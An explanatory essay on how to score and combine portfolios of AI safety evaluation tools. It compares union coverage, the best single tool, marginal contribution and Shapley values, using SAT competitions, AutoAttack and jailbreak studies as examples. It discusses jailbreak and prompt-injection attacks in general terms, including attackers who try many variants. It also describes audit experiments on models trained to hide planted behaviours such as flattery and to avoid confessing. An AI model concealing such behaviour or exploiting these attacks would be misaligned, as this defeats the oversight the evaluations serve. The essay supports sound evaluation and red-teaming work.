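# Scoring and combining portfolios of AI safety evaluation tools

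## The table of results behind every score

An AI safety assessment is an organised attempt to find out whether an AI system does harmful or unwanted things, and under what conditions. Assessors rarely trust a single method. They attack the system, put it through simulated situations, look at its internal workings and occasionally try to prove something about it. A tool is any method run on a system to assess its safety, and a portfolio is a set of tools that assessors use together on the same material.

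Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, shows how large a portfolio can get. Anthropic sent the model requests it should refuse. An outside firm, Gray Swan, tried 1,804 attacks that it had selected from public hacking contests, and also ran an automated attacker that had practised on earlier Claude models. A separate investigator model held about 4,100 sessions with the new model to look for bad behaviour, and researchers analysed the model's internals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and new automated attacks. Each activity produces its own results, and somebody then has to decide what the overall assessment should report.

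### The members of a portfolio

An attack is a search for failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming, the usual name for this work, as an exercise in which people or automated systems play the adversary to find vulnerabilities. In prompt injection, a common attack on AI agents, the attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent may read and obey.

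A verifier is a program that checks a precisely stated property, for instance that no small change to a given image will alter a neural network's classification of it. It either proves the property or produces a counterexample, unless it runs out of time first. Verifiers can give evaluators more confidence than testing does, but Bengio and colleagues caution that current methods rest on assumptions and are rarely competitive in practice.

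Evaluations estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic gave 61 malicious coding requests to Mythos 5.1, ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time.

Auditing agents are language models instructed to investigate another model for hidden behaviour. To test these agents, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained away most of their tendency to confess. An agent talked to each model, used any extra tools the researchers had given it, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

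A test case is a single item that an assessor runs a tool on. Depending on the kind of tool, it may be a harmful request, a property to verify or a whole model with something planted in it. A human or automated judge must also decide whether the tool succeeded on each test case. In *AuditBench*, the judge was a language model that compared the ten guesses with the truth.

### Why solver competitions met the question first

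Computer scientists were arguing about how to score a collection of tools well before anyone assessed chatbots. The problem came up in competitions between solvers, which are programs that read a mathematical problem in a standard format and try to answer it within a time limit. The best-known series is for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables are each either true or false, and must decide whether some choice of values makes the formula true. For example, "x or y, and not x" is satisfiable because it is true when x is false and y is true, while "x, and not x" is unsatisfiable because x can't be both true and false. Real inputs are much larger, because engineers translate planning problems and hardware checks into formulas of this kind.

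*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) dates the first competitions to the early 1990s. In the 2020 main track, every solver received the same 400 formulas (called instances in solver papers) and had 5,000 seconds for each. The SAT Competition summary for 2025 lists 26 sequential solvers on 400 formulas, which makes a grid of 10,400 results. The 2026 main-track winner solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a research group's account of that summer's conference.

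The scoring question came up early at these events partly because individual results are unusually easy to judge, so people argued instead about how to add them up. A solver that answers "satisfiable" must supply values that satisfy the formula, which anyone can check. In the main track, a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" must supply a proof, which a separate program checks. In 2020 the organisers disqualified six main-track entries for supplying values that did not satisfy the formula, and demoted four more for invalid proofs.

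The other is that solvers have different strengths, so people began to enter combinations of them. Xu, Hutter and colleagues report in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* that two such entries won seven gold medals and sixteen others at the 2011 competition. This made it less clear what the event was ranking, because a combination that wins by running other people's solvers may not represent the state of the art, and if it does, it is unclear how much credit each of those solvers deserves. By 2020 the organisers had confined combinations of different authors' solvers to a separate track, mainly to encourage people to write new solvers.

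The organisers could also rank the ordinary entries in several ways. A 2009 ranking went by the number of formulas solved, with total time as the tie-breaker. The 2020 ranking used a penalised running time called PAR-2, which gives a solver one point for each second it needs and 10,000 points for each formula it fails to solve. The lowest total wins. The 2026 rules, in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, keep PAR-2. For a neighbouring contest on program-verification problems, the tables in *CHC-COMP 2023* (2024) give the number of problems each solver answered and, in a column headed "#unique", the number that no other solver answered. Only the first count decides the ranking.

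### A small grid

All these scores are computed from a results table, which has a row for each tool, a column for each test case, and a record in each cell of what the tool achieved on that case. A small invented example is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose the tools are four attacks, the cases are ten harmful requests, and a tick means that the attack got the system to comply.

| Tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
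|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 6 |
| A2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 6 |
| B | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 3 |
| C | | | | | | | | ✓ | | | 1 |
| At least one tool | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |

Tool A2 is a near-copy of A, perhaps the same attack with a few settings changed. The solvers that Xu and colleagues studied included a similar pair, two versions of a program called March. Each version solved 51.0% of the random formulas that at least one solver in the study could solve, and the correlation between their running times was 0.9974.

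The individual scores are 6, 6, 3 and 1, with a mean of 4. The best single tool is the one that succeeds on the most cases by itself, and here A and A2 tie with 6. Union coverage is the share of cases on which at least one tool succeeds, here 8 of 10. No tool succeeds on cases 9 and 10, and the grid alone doesn't show whether the system is safe there or the attacks were too weak.

The best single tool and the union use the same two operations in a different order. Write r(t, c) = 1 if tool t succeeds on case c, and 0 if it does not. Then:

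- best single tool = max over t of [ sum over c of r(t, c) ]
- number of cases in the union = sum over c of [ max over t of r(t, c) ]

The best single score is the largest row total, and the union is the sum of the best entry from each column. The union is therefore at least as large as the best single score, which is at least as large as the mean. The union equals the best single score only when one tool covers everything the others cover.

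Duplicate tools also shift the mean but not the best single score or the union. If A2 leaves the portfolio, the mean drops from 4 to about 3.3, while the best single score stays at 6 and the union at 8. If someone adds a third copy of A instead, the mean rises to 4.4. In both cases, the system and the set of requests known to break it stay the same. That makes the mean a poor summary of a portfolio, since anyone can change it by submitting the same tool twice.

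The *SAT 2009 Competition* ranking for lightly modified versions of one solver, MiniSat, is a real grid with the same structure. It covers 292 formulas. The seven ranked entries solved between 119 and 149 each, about 130 on average. Together, the submitted solvers solved 169, which is 20 more than the best entry solved alone. So it is risky to assume that a near-copy adds nothing before looking at the columns.

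### What goes into a cell

In the invented grid, a tool either succeeds or fails, but in tests on language models, the same attack on the same request may work on one try and fail on the next. Whoever builds the table has to decide how many tries to run for each cell and how many must succeed for the cell to count as a success. These choices can change the result considerably.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, without the extra detectors that Anthropic can add, 9.26% of all attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The scenario count is a union over one tool's repeated attempts, whereas the grid above takes the union over different tools. Both numbers are correct attack success rates, but comparisons between models depend on which one is used. Against Claude Opus 5, with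 thinking enabled, Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and at least once in 27 scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore looks about three and a half times as easy to break as Opus 5 when measured by attempts, but only slightly easier when measured by scenarios.

*AuditBench* leaves each cell of its table as a success rate over 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations of their agent against each of the 56 models. In the basic configuration, the agent could only chat with its target, and it named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Another configuration also gave it transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that holds long conversations with a model from a list of starting instructions. That agent did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%. A reader who saw only these averages might well discard Petri, but the two agents succeeded on different kinds of models. On models that deferred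 too readily to users, the agent with Petri succeeded in 41 of 64 runs and the basic agent in 17. On models with a planted attitude to animal welfare, the agent with Petri succeeded in 37 runs and the basic agent in 60.

Union coverage describes the results of separate runs and does not predict how one agent will perform with all the tools. When assessors run tools separately and pool the findings, adding a tool can never lower the union, but giving a single agent another tool can lower its success rate. In the same experiment, the *AuditBench* agents kept their ordinary chat access in every configuration, yet a technique meant to push the target towards honesty cut the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

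### What the score is for

People who disagree about the right score often have different decisions in mind. The SAT competition has served several purposes from the start. *SATzilla* (2011), a paper on an early solver combination, lists among them tracking the state of the art, assessing and promoting new solvers, and finding new hard problems. Safety assessments also mix their purposes, and it helps to separate three of them.

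A developer deciding whether to release a system, or a regulator overseeing that decision, is judging the system. For them, the important fact in the grid is that eight of the ten harmful requests can get through, and a higher number would mean a less safe system. It hardly matters which attack succeeded, and a report that gave only A's result would leave out two known failures.

People who build or fund tools are judging the tools, so a high number is good news for them. The union is of little use to them because it would be 8 with or without A2. The individual scores are more informative but can also mislead. Tool C has the lowest score in the grid, but it is the only tool that broke case 8.

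An assessor with a limited budget has to decide which tools to run on a new version of the system. On this grid, A, B and C together reach all eight cases, so A2 looks like the tool to drop. That conclusion holds only if the next batch of cases resembles the last one, and the grid doesn't record how much time or money each tool takes. If C took a month of expert time and the other tools an afternoon each, the assessor might reasonably choose differently.

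There are three main positions on what an assessment should report. The first is to report the portfolio's best result, 8 of 10 in the example. Solver researchers would call this the score of the virtual best solver, an imaginary program that always picks the right solver for each case. The second is to credit each tool with what it adds. The credit can be the tool's marginal contribution, which is how much the portfolio's score falls without it, or its Shapley value, which is its added score averaged over every order in which the tools could have joined. The third is to publish the scores 6, 6, 3 and 1 without combining them, each with a description of the method that produced it.

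## The case for reporting the portfolio's best result

The argument for reporting the union is that an attacker who wants a harmful answer from a model needs only one method that works. If three attacks fail on a request and a fourth succeeds, the attacker still gets the answer. In the small grid of ten requests, at least one attack succeeds on eight, so on this view eight is the number to report.

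*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses an invented example to show how a list of results can mislead. A classifier makes errors on 3% of its inputs under one attack, 11% under another and 99% under a third. Anyone who has the third attack can fool the classifier almost every time, so the defence has failed, even though two of the three figures look reassuring and the mean is about 38%. Goodfellow was writing about image classifiers, and researchers in that field worked out most of the argument before anyone applied it to chatbots.

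### Two different worst cases

"The worst case over all the attacks" can mean either the best single attack's success rate or the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds (the union). Goodfellow called a table that reports the best single rate a "Worst Attack Table", and called the procedure that picks the best attack for each case "attack bundling". He complained that papers commonly reported the best single rate as if it were the worst case.

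His smallest example has two images and two attacks. Attack 1 fools the classifier on the first image only, and attack 2 on the second image only. Each attack has a 50% success rate, so the Worst Attack Table gives 50%. An attacker who can choose an attack for each image succeeds on both, so the union's success rate is 100%.

The gap can get much larger. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and each attack works on a different single image. The best single rate is then 1/n, while the union is still 100%. With a hundred attacks, the table would show a 1% error rate for a classifier that an attacker can fool on every image.

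Another reason to prefer the union doesn't depend on what attackers are like. When an attack fails, some other attack that nobody ran might have worked. Both figures are therefore lower bounds on the share of cases that are breakable in principle, so the higher one is closer to the true share.

### From lists of attacks to AutoAttack

An adversarial image is an image changed so slightly that its correct label stays the same, but a classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually rate a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Stronger attacks lower this number. The exact value is generally too hard to compute, so researchers use attacks to find an upper limit on it.

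The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks researchers to report

- mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

Here x is a test image, a is an attack, and f is 1 if the classifier labels the attacked image correctly and 0 if it does not. The formula takes the minimum over attacks before averaging over images, so an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. This is the union with success and failure swapped. It also avoids split comparisons, where each of two defences does better against a different attack, provided that both face attackers with the same powers. The checklist acknowledges that the result for the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-image figure, and warns against running many nearly identical attacks.

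*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned this advice into a standard package called AutoAttack. It contains four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Three use the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the image, and the fourth uses only its output scores. The settings are fixed because defences had often looked strong only when their inventors tuned the attacks badly.

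Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. For all but one model, it found a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 models.

Little of this came from combining the attacks. On 41 of the 46 models in the main results table, the strongest single attack was within one point of the union, and the largest gap was about 2.2 points. But the strongest attack varied by model, so for image classifiers the union has mainly protected against relying on the wrong one. On one model, a gradient attack left an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48%, while two of the others reduced it to zero.

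The portfolio's best result can also come very close to the true value. One classifier of handwritten digits had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96%, so the attack missed failures on no more than 0.64% of the test images, though few defences have a proof that tight.

### What came after AutoAttack

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard of defences. They run its four attacks in sequence and give each one only the images that survived the earlier attacks, which yields the same union with less computing. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

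Croce and colleagues allowed for the limits of a fixed package in two ways. They exclude some types of defence, such as classifiers with random components, which can hinder the standard attacks without being much more robust. They also publish a second figure for each defence, the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any outside evaluation has found. Outside evaluations may use attacks designed for that defence.

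Later projects changed how the attacks are chosen. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write a working attack on each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to the defence broke 12 recent language-model defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. A union over a fixed list of old attacks can therefore greatly overstate a defence's robustness.

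The union is also used to score the attacks themselves. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues pooled the results of all the attacks on a model to get the best known result for each permitted size of change, then scored each of 102 attacks by how close it came. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, apparently because of details such as the number of restarts. An assessor who includes a strong attack in the portfolio can therefore still be running a weak implementation of it.

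Some researchers think AutoAttack is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that, at the default setting, even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images, so the attacks would seldom succeed in practice. This objection is about which attacks belong in the portfolio, a choice that matters more when the score is the worst case over them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study comparing many image classifiers, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without special training below 10% accuracy. Worst-case scores are of little use for ranking systems when almost all of them fail.

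For other purposes the figure isn't strict enough, because it takes the worst case over attacks but still averages over images. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't measure how easily the most vulnerable images can be attacked. For a safety assessment, one very dangerous request that gets through may matter more than ten mild ones.

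### The gap in language models

On language models, the success rates of the best single attack and the union can differ by far more than two points. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two families of jailbreaks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The attacker must choose settings for each family, and papers typically report the success rate for only one or a few combinations of settings. Maple and colleagues treated each combination as a separate variant and proposed reporting two measures alongside the best rate.

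The first is union coverage, taken over variants instead of tools. If V is the set of variants, S(v) the set of requests that variant v breaks, and P the set of all requests tested, then

- union coverage = | union over v in V of S(v) | / | P |

The Variant Sensitivity Measure, or VSM, compares the best variant with the average one:

- VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

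A VSM of 0 means all the variants do equally well, while a value near 1 means the best rate is far from typical.

| Attack family | Model | Best variant | Union | Mean | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 39.7% | 0.425 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 51.6% | 0.312 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 15.9% | 0.803 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 7.1% | 0.864 |
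| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 2.7% | 0.842 |

The union exceeds the best variant by 18 to 33 points. The last row is perhaps the most worrying for a developer. A developer who saw only the best rate would think about one request in six was vulnerable, but the variants together broke more than two in five.

For bijection learning, the union and the mean both cover 36 variants. For PAIR, the mean covers nine variants (three templates at three search lengths), but the union in the table covers only the three templates at the greatest length. Adding the other six could not have lowered the PAIR unions.

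A reader can't work out the union from the separate success rates. On Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates at the greatest length had rates of 53%, 55% and 69%, which are compatible with any union from 69% to 100%. If the templates had succeeded independently, the expected union would have been about 93%. The actual union was 88%, which suggests that they tended to fail on the same requests. Calculating the union requires the results for each request, which is why Maple and colleagues want authors to report it themselves. This takes little extra work when the authors have already run the variants.

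VSM seems less useful than union coverage, because it depends heavily on how many weak variants the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, six of the 36 bijection variants share the most effective value of one setting. If the tester had run only those six, the mean would have been 65.7% instead of 15.9%, and VSM would have fallen from 0.80 to about 0.19. Union coverage would have fallen only from 100% to 95%. A high VSM may mean that the attack is fragile, or just that the tester tried many settings that no sensible attacker would use.

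Maple and colleagues consider the objection that the best rate is enough because it represents what an attacker can actually do. They agree that the threat is real and would keep reporting the rate. But an attacker can use more than one variant. If a developer blocked every request that the best bijection variant broke on Mistral-7B, other variants would still work on 19 of the 100 requests.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to current systems, because the three models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the ones companies now deploy. Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because of the cost. Running 36 variants also means at least 36 tries at each request, and some of the gain may come from the extra tries alone. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance of success per try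 becomes about 60% over 90 independent tries, and note that picking from many responses can amplify a judge's errors.

### When an attacker resembles the oracle

An attacker who achieves the full union is the counterpart of the virtual best solver. The organisers of the SAT 2009 Competition's *minisat hack track* described this as a solver with a perfect oracle that instantly guesses which entrant will do best on each formula. They also described it as the result of running all the entrants in parallel and taking the first answer.

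Xu and colleagues stress that nobody can run the virtual best solver on a new formula, because it is an oracle that picks a solver only after every solver has been timed on that formula. A real program has to choose beforehand. They built one, SATzilla 2011, which examines each formula and predicts which solver to use. They compared it with the virtual best solver and the gold medallists on the 2011 competition formulas, testing it only on formulas held back from its training.

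| Type of formula | Gold medallist | SATzilla 2011 | Virtual best solver | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.7% | 27.7% |
| Crafted | 54.3% | 66.0% | 76.3% | 53.2% |
| Random | 68.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% | 90.1% |

The percentages are shares of formulas solved, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the medallist's score and the oracle's SATzilla 2011 closed. On random formulas it came close to the oracle. On application formulas, which come from practical problems, it closed little more than a quarter of the gap, even though it had training data and solvers that the competing combinations had lacked. Even when some solver in the collection can handle a formula, it can be hard to know in advance which one.

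The three columns of scores correspond roughly to three kinds of attacker. The medallist is like someone who uses one favourite attack on every target. The selector is like an experienced attacker who gets one attempt at each target and picks the method to suit it. The union represents an attacker who always picks correctly. If attacks behave at all like SAT solvers, the union could overstate what the experienced attacker achieves by about ten points, or by very little.

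The union is easier to justify when it is described as running every method in parallel. An attacker who can try every method doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. This requires that retrying is easy and that the attacker can see which method worked. Both conditions hold almost perfectly when the attacker has a copy of the model, which anyone can get if its weights are open. Goodfellow notes that such an attacker can run all the attacks privately and use only the successful one on the real target. Someone who can query a hosted model and read its replies is in a similar position, though retrying is harder.

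Goodfellow also lists situations in which the assumption does not hold. A service may ban accounts that appear to be trying out attacks. The attacker may not know the starting input ahead of time and may have little time to respond once it appears. If the model's output varies from run to run, an attack that worked in testing may fail in the real attempt. Prompt injection can involve several of these difficulties, because a person who hides an instruction in an email to somebody else's agent may get one chance and never see the result. Even a person who gets a full answer to a dangerous technical question may be unable to tell whether it is correct.

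An assessor who pools the results of auditing agents also has trouble seeing which guesses are correct. In the *AuditBench* experiment, the judge was told which behaviour the researchers had planted, so it could pick out a correct guess from any agent. An assessor auditing a new model does not have that information. Pooling one run from each of the 13 agent configurations would produce up to 130 guesses about what is wrong with the model. The union would count the case as a success if any guess was right, but the assessor would still have to find out which one.

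Some failures happen without an attacker, as when a model flatters its users or gives bad medical advice in ordinary conversation. The developer then needs to know how often the failure happens, and a union over many deliberate attempts to provoke it would be a poor estimate of that rate.

### A score that can only rise

Adding a tool to a portfolio never lowers its union. In Xu and colleagues' data, an oracle over 18 ordinary solvers solved 84.3% of the application formulas, and an oracle over all 31 entrants solved 84.7%. On the crafted formulas, going from 15 solvers to 25 raised the oracle's figure from 73.7% to 76.3%.

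This is harmless in a solver competition, where a higher score is better, but in a safety assessment it makes the same system look worse when the assessor is more thorough. An assessor who ran only attack A on the ten requests would report six failures, and one who ran all four attacks would report eight. A developer who wanted a flattering report would have reason to hire the first assessor, and a reader comparing two systems might conclude that the less carefully tested one was safer.

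Extra testing changed the ranking on the RobustBench leaderboard. A defence called MeanSparse, which modifies a model someone else trained, scored 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest on the list. A further evaluation with adapted attacks lowered that to 73.10%, just below the current leader's 73.71%. The same thing happened on RobustBench's list for a second set of images, where its score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, against 42.66% for the leader. Other defences on the first list fell further, one from 71.28% to 64.20% and another from 18.50% to 7.40%.

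On that first list, 83 of the 99 entries have the same figure in both columns. This could mean that outside attackers tried and did no better than AutoAttack, or that nobody tried, and the figures don't show which.

The union is still the right number for a single system. The extra attacks on MeanSparse only corrected an overestimate of its robustness, and a developer should want that correction before release. Problems arise when people compare unions from portfolios of different strength. RobustBench therefore reports two separate figures, one from the same four attacks for every system, which allows comparison, and one from whatever attacks anyone has found. Designers can still adapt their defences to four attacks known in advance, and Croce and colleagues invited outside attacks partly to prevent that.

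## The case for scoring each tool by what it adds

Ranking tools by their own success rates encourages copying. In the small grid, A2, a near-copy of A, ties for first place, while C comes last despite breaking a request that no other attack broke. Someone who wants a good rank in the next round would do better to copy A and change a few settings than to look for a new method.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the complaint with two imaginary SAT solvers. MiniSAT′++ improves some components of MiniSAT, a well-known solver that many others build on, but it may solve hardly any formulas that its predecessor couldn't. NewSAT works in a radically different way. It does badly on most formulas but extremely well on a narrow class, and it may be the first solver to handle some that no other technique can solve. If organisers rank by average performance, MiniSAT′++ has a good chance of a medal, while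 NewSAT would be unlikely to qualify for the final phase, so its author might never submit it.

### The purse

The organisers of the SAT Competition had tried to correct this in 2005, when Allen Van Gelder, one of the judges, proposed a scheme named after the prize money in horse racing. SAT Competition's *Overview of the competition* (2005) sets out the tentative rules. The solvers that solved a formula split its "solution purse", normally 1,000 points, equally. Each solver would get about 33 points for a formula that thirty of them solved, and all 1,000 for one that no other solver could.

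The organisers liked this because it gave more credit for hard formulas without anyone having to rate their difficulty. They also thought it improved on the "state-of-the-art contributor" label from CASC, a contest for theorem provers, which goes to any program that solves a problem no other entrant solves. Under that definition, solving a problem earns no credit whether two of 40 solvers can do it or 30 can. The purse gives each of them 500 points in the first case and 33 in the second.

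Two smaller refinements rewarded speed and breadth. Each formula also had a speed purse, which the solvers that solved it shared in proportion to a speed factor, the time limit divided by one plus the seconds used. Each series of related formulas had a purse split equally among the solvers that solved at least one of them.

The scheme changed the rankings noticeably. These are four of the ten finalists on crafted formulas, which people design to be difficult, from Le Berre and Simon (2005), in *The SAT 2005 Competition*:

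| Solver | Formulas solved | Purse score |
|---|---|---|
| vallst | 238 | 56,445 |
| SatELiteGTI | 248 | 53,128 |
| TTS 3.0 | 59 | 21,298 |
| Jerusat | 181 | 19,632 |

The solver vallst won despite solving ten fewer formulas than the runner-up. Lower in the ranking, TTS placed above a solver that had solved three times as many formulas.

A later version of TTS produced the best-known result of the purse years. Xu and colleagues recount that in 2007 it won silver with 39 solved formulas, ahead of Minisat, which won bronze with 72. TTS solved 12 formulas that no other entrant solved. At the 2005 rate, those 12 alone would have earned 12,000 points of solution purse.

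A table that SAT Competition (2009) published while reconsidering the rules gives TTS 36,457 points for 37 solved formulas and Minisat 24,601 points for 71. (The counts are slightly below the medal totals, probably because they come from the first stage.) TTS therefore earned about 985 points per formula, and Minisat 346. On another set of formulas from the same year, TTS came very close to being a real NewSAT, solving three formulas and earning 285 points.

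Whether TTS deserved the silver depends on what the medal is for. The organisers came to think that the purse wrongly combined two aims in one ranking. A typical user wants a robust solver, one that is likely to solve whatever formula comes up, and Minisat was plainly better for that. The research community also wants to recognise innovative solvers, and TTS had a good claim to be one.

The other complaint was that a solver's score depended on which others had entered, so adding a third solver could change how two others ranked against each other. The organisers wanted a score that depended only on the formulas, the time and memory limits, and the hardware. Anyone could then run a new solver independently and compare it with the published results, and the organisers could add past winners for reference without changing the current entrants' scores.

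*The SAT 2009 competition results* (Le Berre, Roussel and colleagues, 2009) credits the purse with taking account of power, robustness and speed, and with drawing attention to singular solvers. It also lists arguments against the purse: the scores were hard to check and understand, and perhaps put "too much weight on singularity". When the organisers let the entrants vote, nine chose to rank by the number of formulas solved, with total time as the tie-breaker, and seven chose one of two penalised-time scoring rules. The slides record no votes for keeping the purse.

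### Leaving one tool out

Xu and colleagues took up the question again after the 2011 competition, with the simpler measure of marginal contribution. If v(P) is the score of portfolio P, then

- marginal contribution of tool i = v(P) − v(P without i)

In the small grid, v counts the requests that at least one tool breaks. Removing A or A2 alone loses nothing, because both break the same six requests. Removing B loses case 7, and removing C loses case 8. The marginal contributions of A, A2, B and C are therefore 0, 0, 1 and 1.

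Xu and colleagues rejected scoring a tool by how often the portfolio relies on it, because another tool might have done the same job. Their selector, SATzilla 2011, always began random formulas by briefly running a solver called EagleUP, which solved 51.3% of the formulas that some solver in the collection could solve. But other solvers of the same type could solve nearly all of those, and removing EagleUP would have lowered the share of formulas the portfolio solved by only 2.2 percentage points.

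Some solvers that the competition ranked in the middle added a lot to SATzilla. Sol placed 11th of 24 on crafted formulas, but without it the share of those formulas that SATzilla solved would have fallen by 8.1 percentage points. MPhaseSAT64 placed ninth of 26 on application formulas and had the largest marginal contribution of any solver in that category, 1.6 points. Removing Glucose2, which won the category, would have lowered the share solved by only 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues suggested that future competitions award "portfolio contributor" or "uniqueness" medals, and let any solver through the first phase if it solved a formula that no other entrant could.

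These figures measure contributions to a working selector, which sometimes picks the wrong solver. A solver's contribution to the oracle, which always picks the right one, can be quite different. Sparrow, the strongest solver on random formulas, added 4.9 points to the selector and 2.4 to the oracle. Removing a solver can even improve a working portfolio. SATzilla did 0.4 points better without Adaptg2wsat11, though Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to small training sets.

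The distinction also applies to safety tools. The oracle's version is appropriate when assessors run several attacks separately and pool the successes, but they need the working version when they give all the tools to one auditing agent. By the latter measure, the technique for encouraging honesty in the *AuditBench* experiment contributed about −13 points.

Marginal contribution undervalues tools that are similar to each other. The two near-identical versions of March contributed 0 and 0.2 points individually, but the portfolio lost 4.0 points when Xu and colleagues removed both. Six local-search solvers, which start from a guess and keep adjusting it, had individual contributions totaling 8.1 points, but the portfolio lost 22.5 points when all six were removed. In the small grid, A and A2 each score 0, but removing both loses cases 1 to 4.

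Scoring similar tools as a group, as Xu and colleagues did, shows what the group is worth. But someone still has to decide which tools belong together, and the group's score doesn't show how to divide the credit among them. Marginal contributions are also open to sabotage. Without A2, A's marginal contribution would be 4, the highest in the grid, and a rival could reduce it to 0 by submitting a copy of A.

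### Two competitions that used it

The Sparkle SAT Challenge (2018) ranked its entrants by marginal contribution alone. The organisers built a selector from all the submitted solvers and measured its PAR-2 score, the penalised running time that the main SAT Competition also uses, with and without each one. Lower PAR-2 is better, so they defined

- absolute contribution of s = log10 [ PAR-2 without s / PAR-2 with s ]

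and set it to 0 if leaving s out did not make the result worse. Dividing by the total over all solvers gave the relative contribution, which decided the ranking.

On the last leaderboard before the final results, Lingeling led with 32.1% of the total and CaDiCaL came second with 16.2%. Lingeling's absolute contribution of 0.114 means the selector's PAR-2 would have been about 30% higher without it. The organisers also published contributions to a perfect selector, where CaDiCaL led with 17.9% and Lingeling had 16.8%, so first place depended on which selector was used. Dimetheus ranked tenth for the real selector and last for the perfect one, where its share was 0.0006%.

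Shares always add up to 100%, so a solver could double its share because it improved, or because its rivals' contributions shrank as they came to resemble one another. Readers need the absolute figures to tell these cases apart, and Sparkle published them alongside the shares.

SMT-COMP (2024) is an annual contest for satisfiability modulo theories solvers, which work on logical formulas that can also involve things like arithmetic. Its "largest contribution" award is based on the same comparison of the field with and without one solver. Because this award is separate, a robust solver and an unusual one can each win something, which avoids the purse's problem of mixing aims.

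### Averaging over every order

In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to share credit among similar tools without first sorting them into groups. They used the Shapley value, a measure Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of how people who achieve something together might divide the proceeds.

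Suppose the tools join the portfolio one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds on arrival. If the order is A, B, C, A2, then A adds six cases, B adds case 7, C adds case 8, and A2 adds nothing. If A2 comes first, it gets the six and A gets nothing. Any single order is arbitrary, so the Shapley value takes the average over all of them. For n tools,

- Shapley value of i = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [ v(tools before i, plus i) − v(tools before i) ]

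where n! is the number of possible orders, 24 for four tools.

A tool's individual success count is what it adds when it joins the portfolio first, and its marginal contribution is what it adds when it joins last. Fréchette and colleagues argue that each of these scores misses most of the ways a tool can interact with others, while the Shapley value includes both, along with what the tool adds at every position in between.

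The more formal argument is that the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the tools' scores add up to the score of the whole portfolio.
- Dummy player: a tool that adds nothing to any possible portfolio scores 0.
- Symmetry: two tools that add the same amount to every portfolio containing neither of them get the same score.
- Additivity: if someone measures performance as the sum of two other measures, each tool's score is the sum of its scores on those two.

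The alternatives fail largely because they violate efficiency, the condition that the tools' credits add up to the portfolio's total. The portfolio in the grid broke eight requests, but the individual scores add up to 16 and the marginal contributions to 2. Someone who thinks credit need not add up to any particular total has no reason to accept efficiency, so the uniqueness result won't persuade them. But the condition is hard to do without when dividing a fixed prize or budget.

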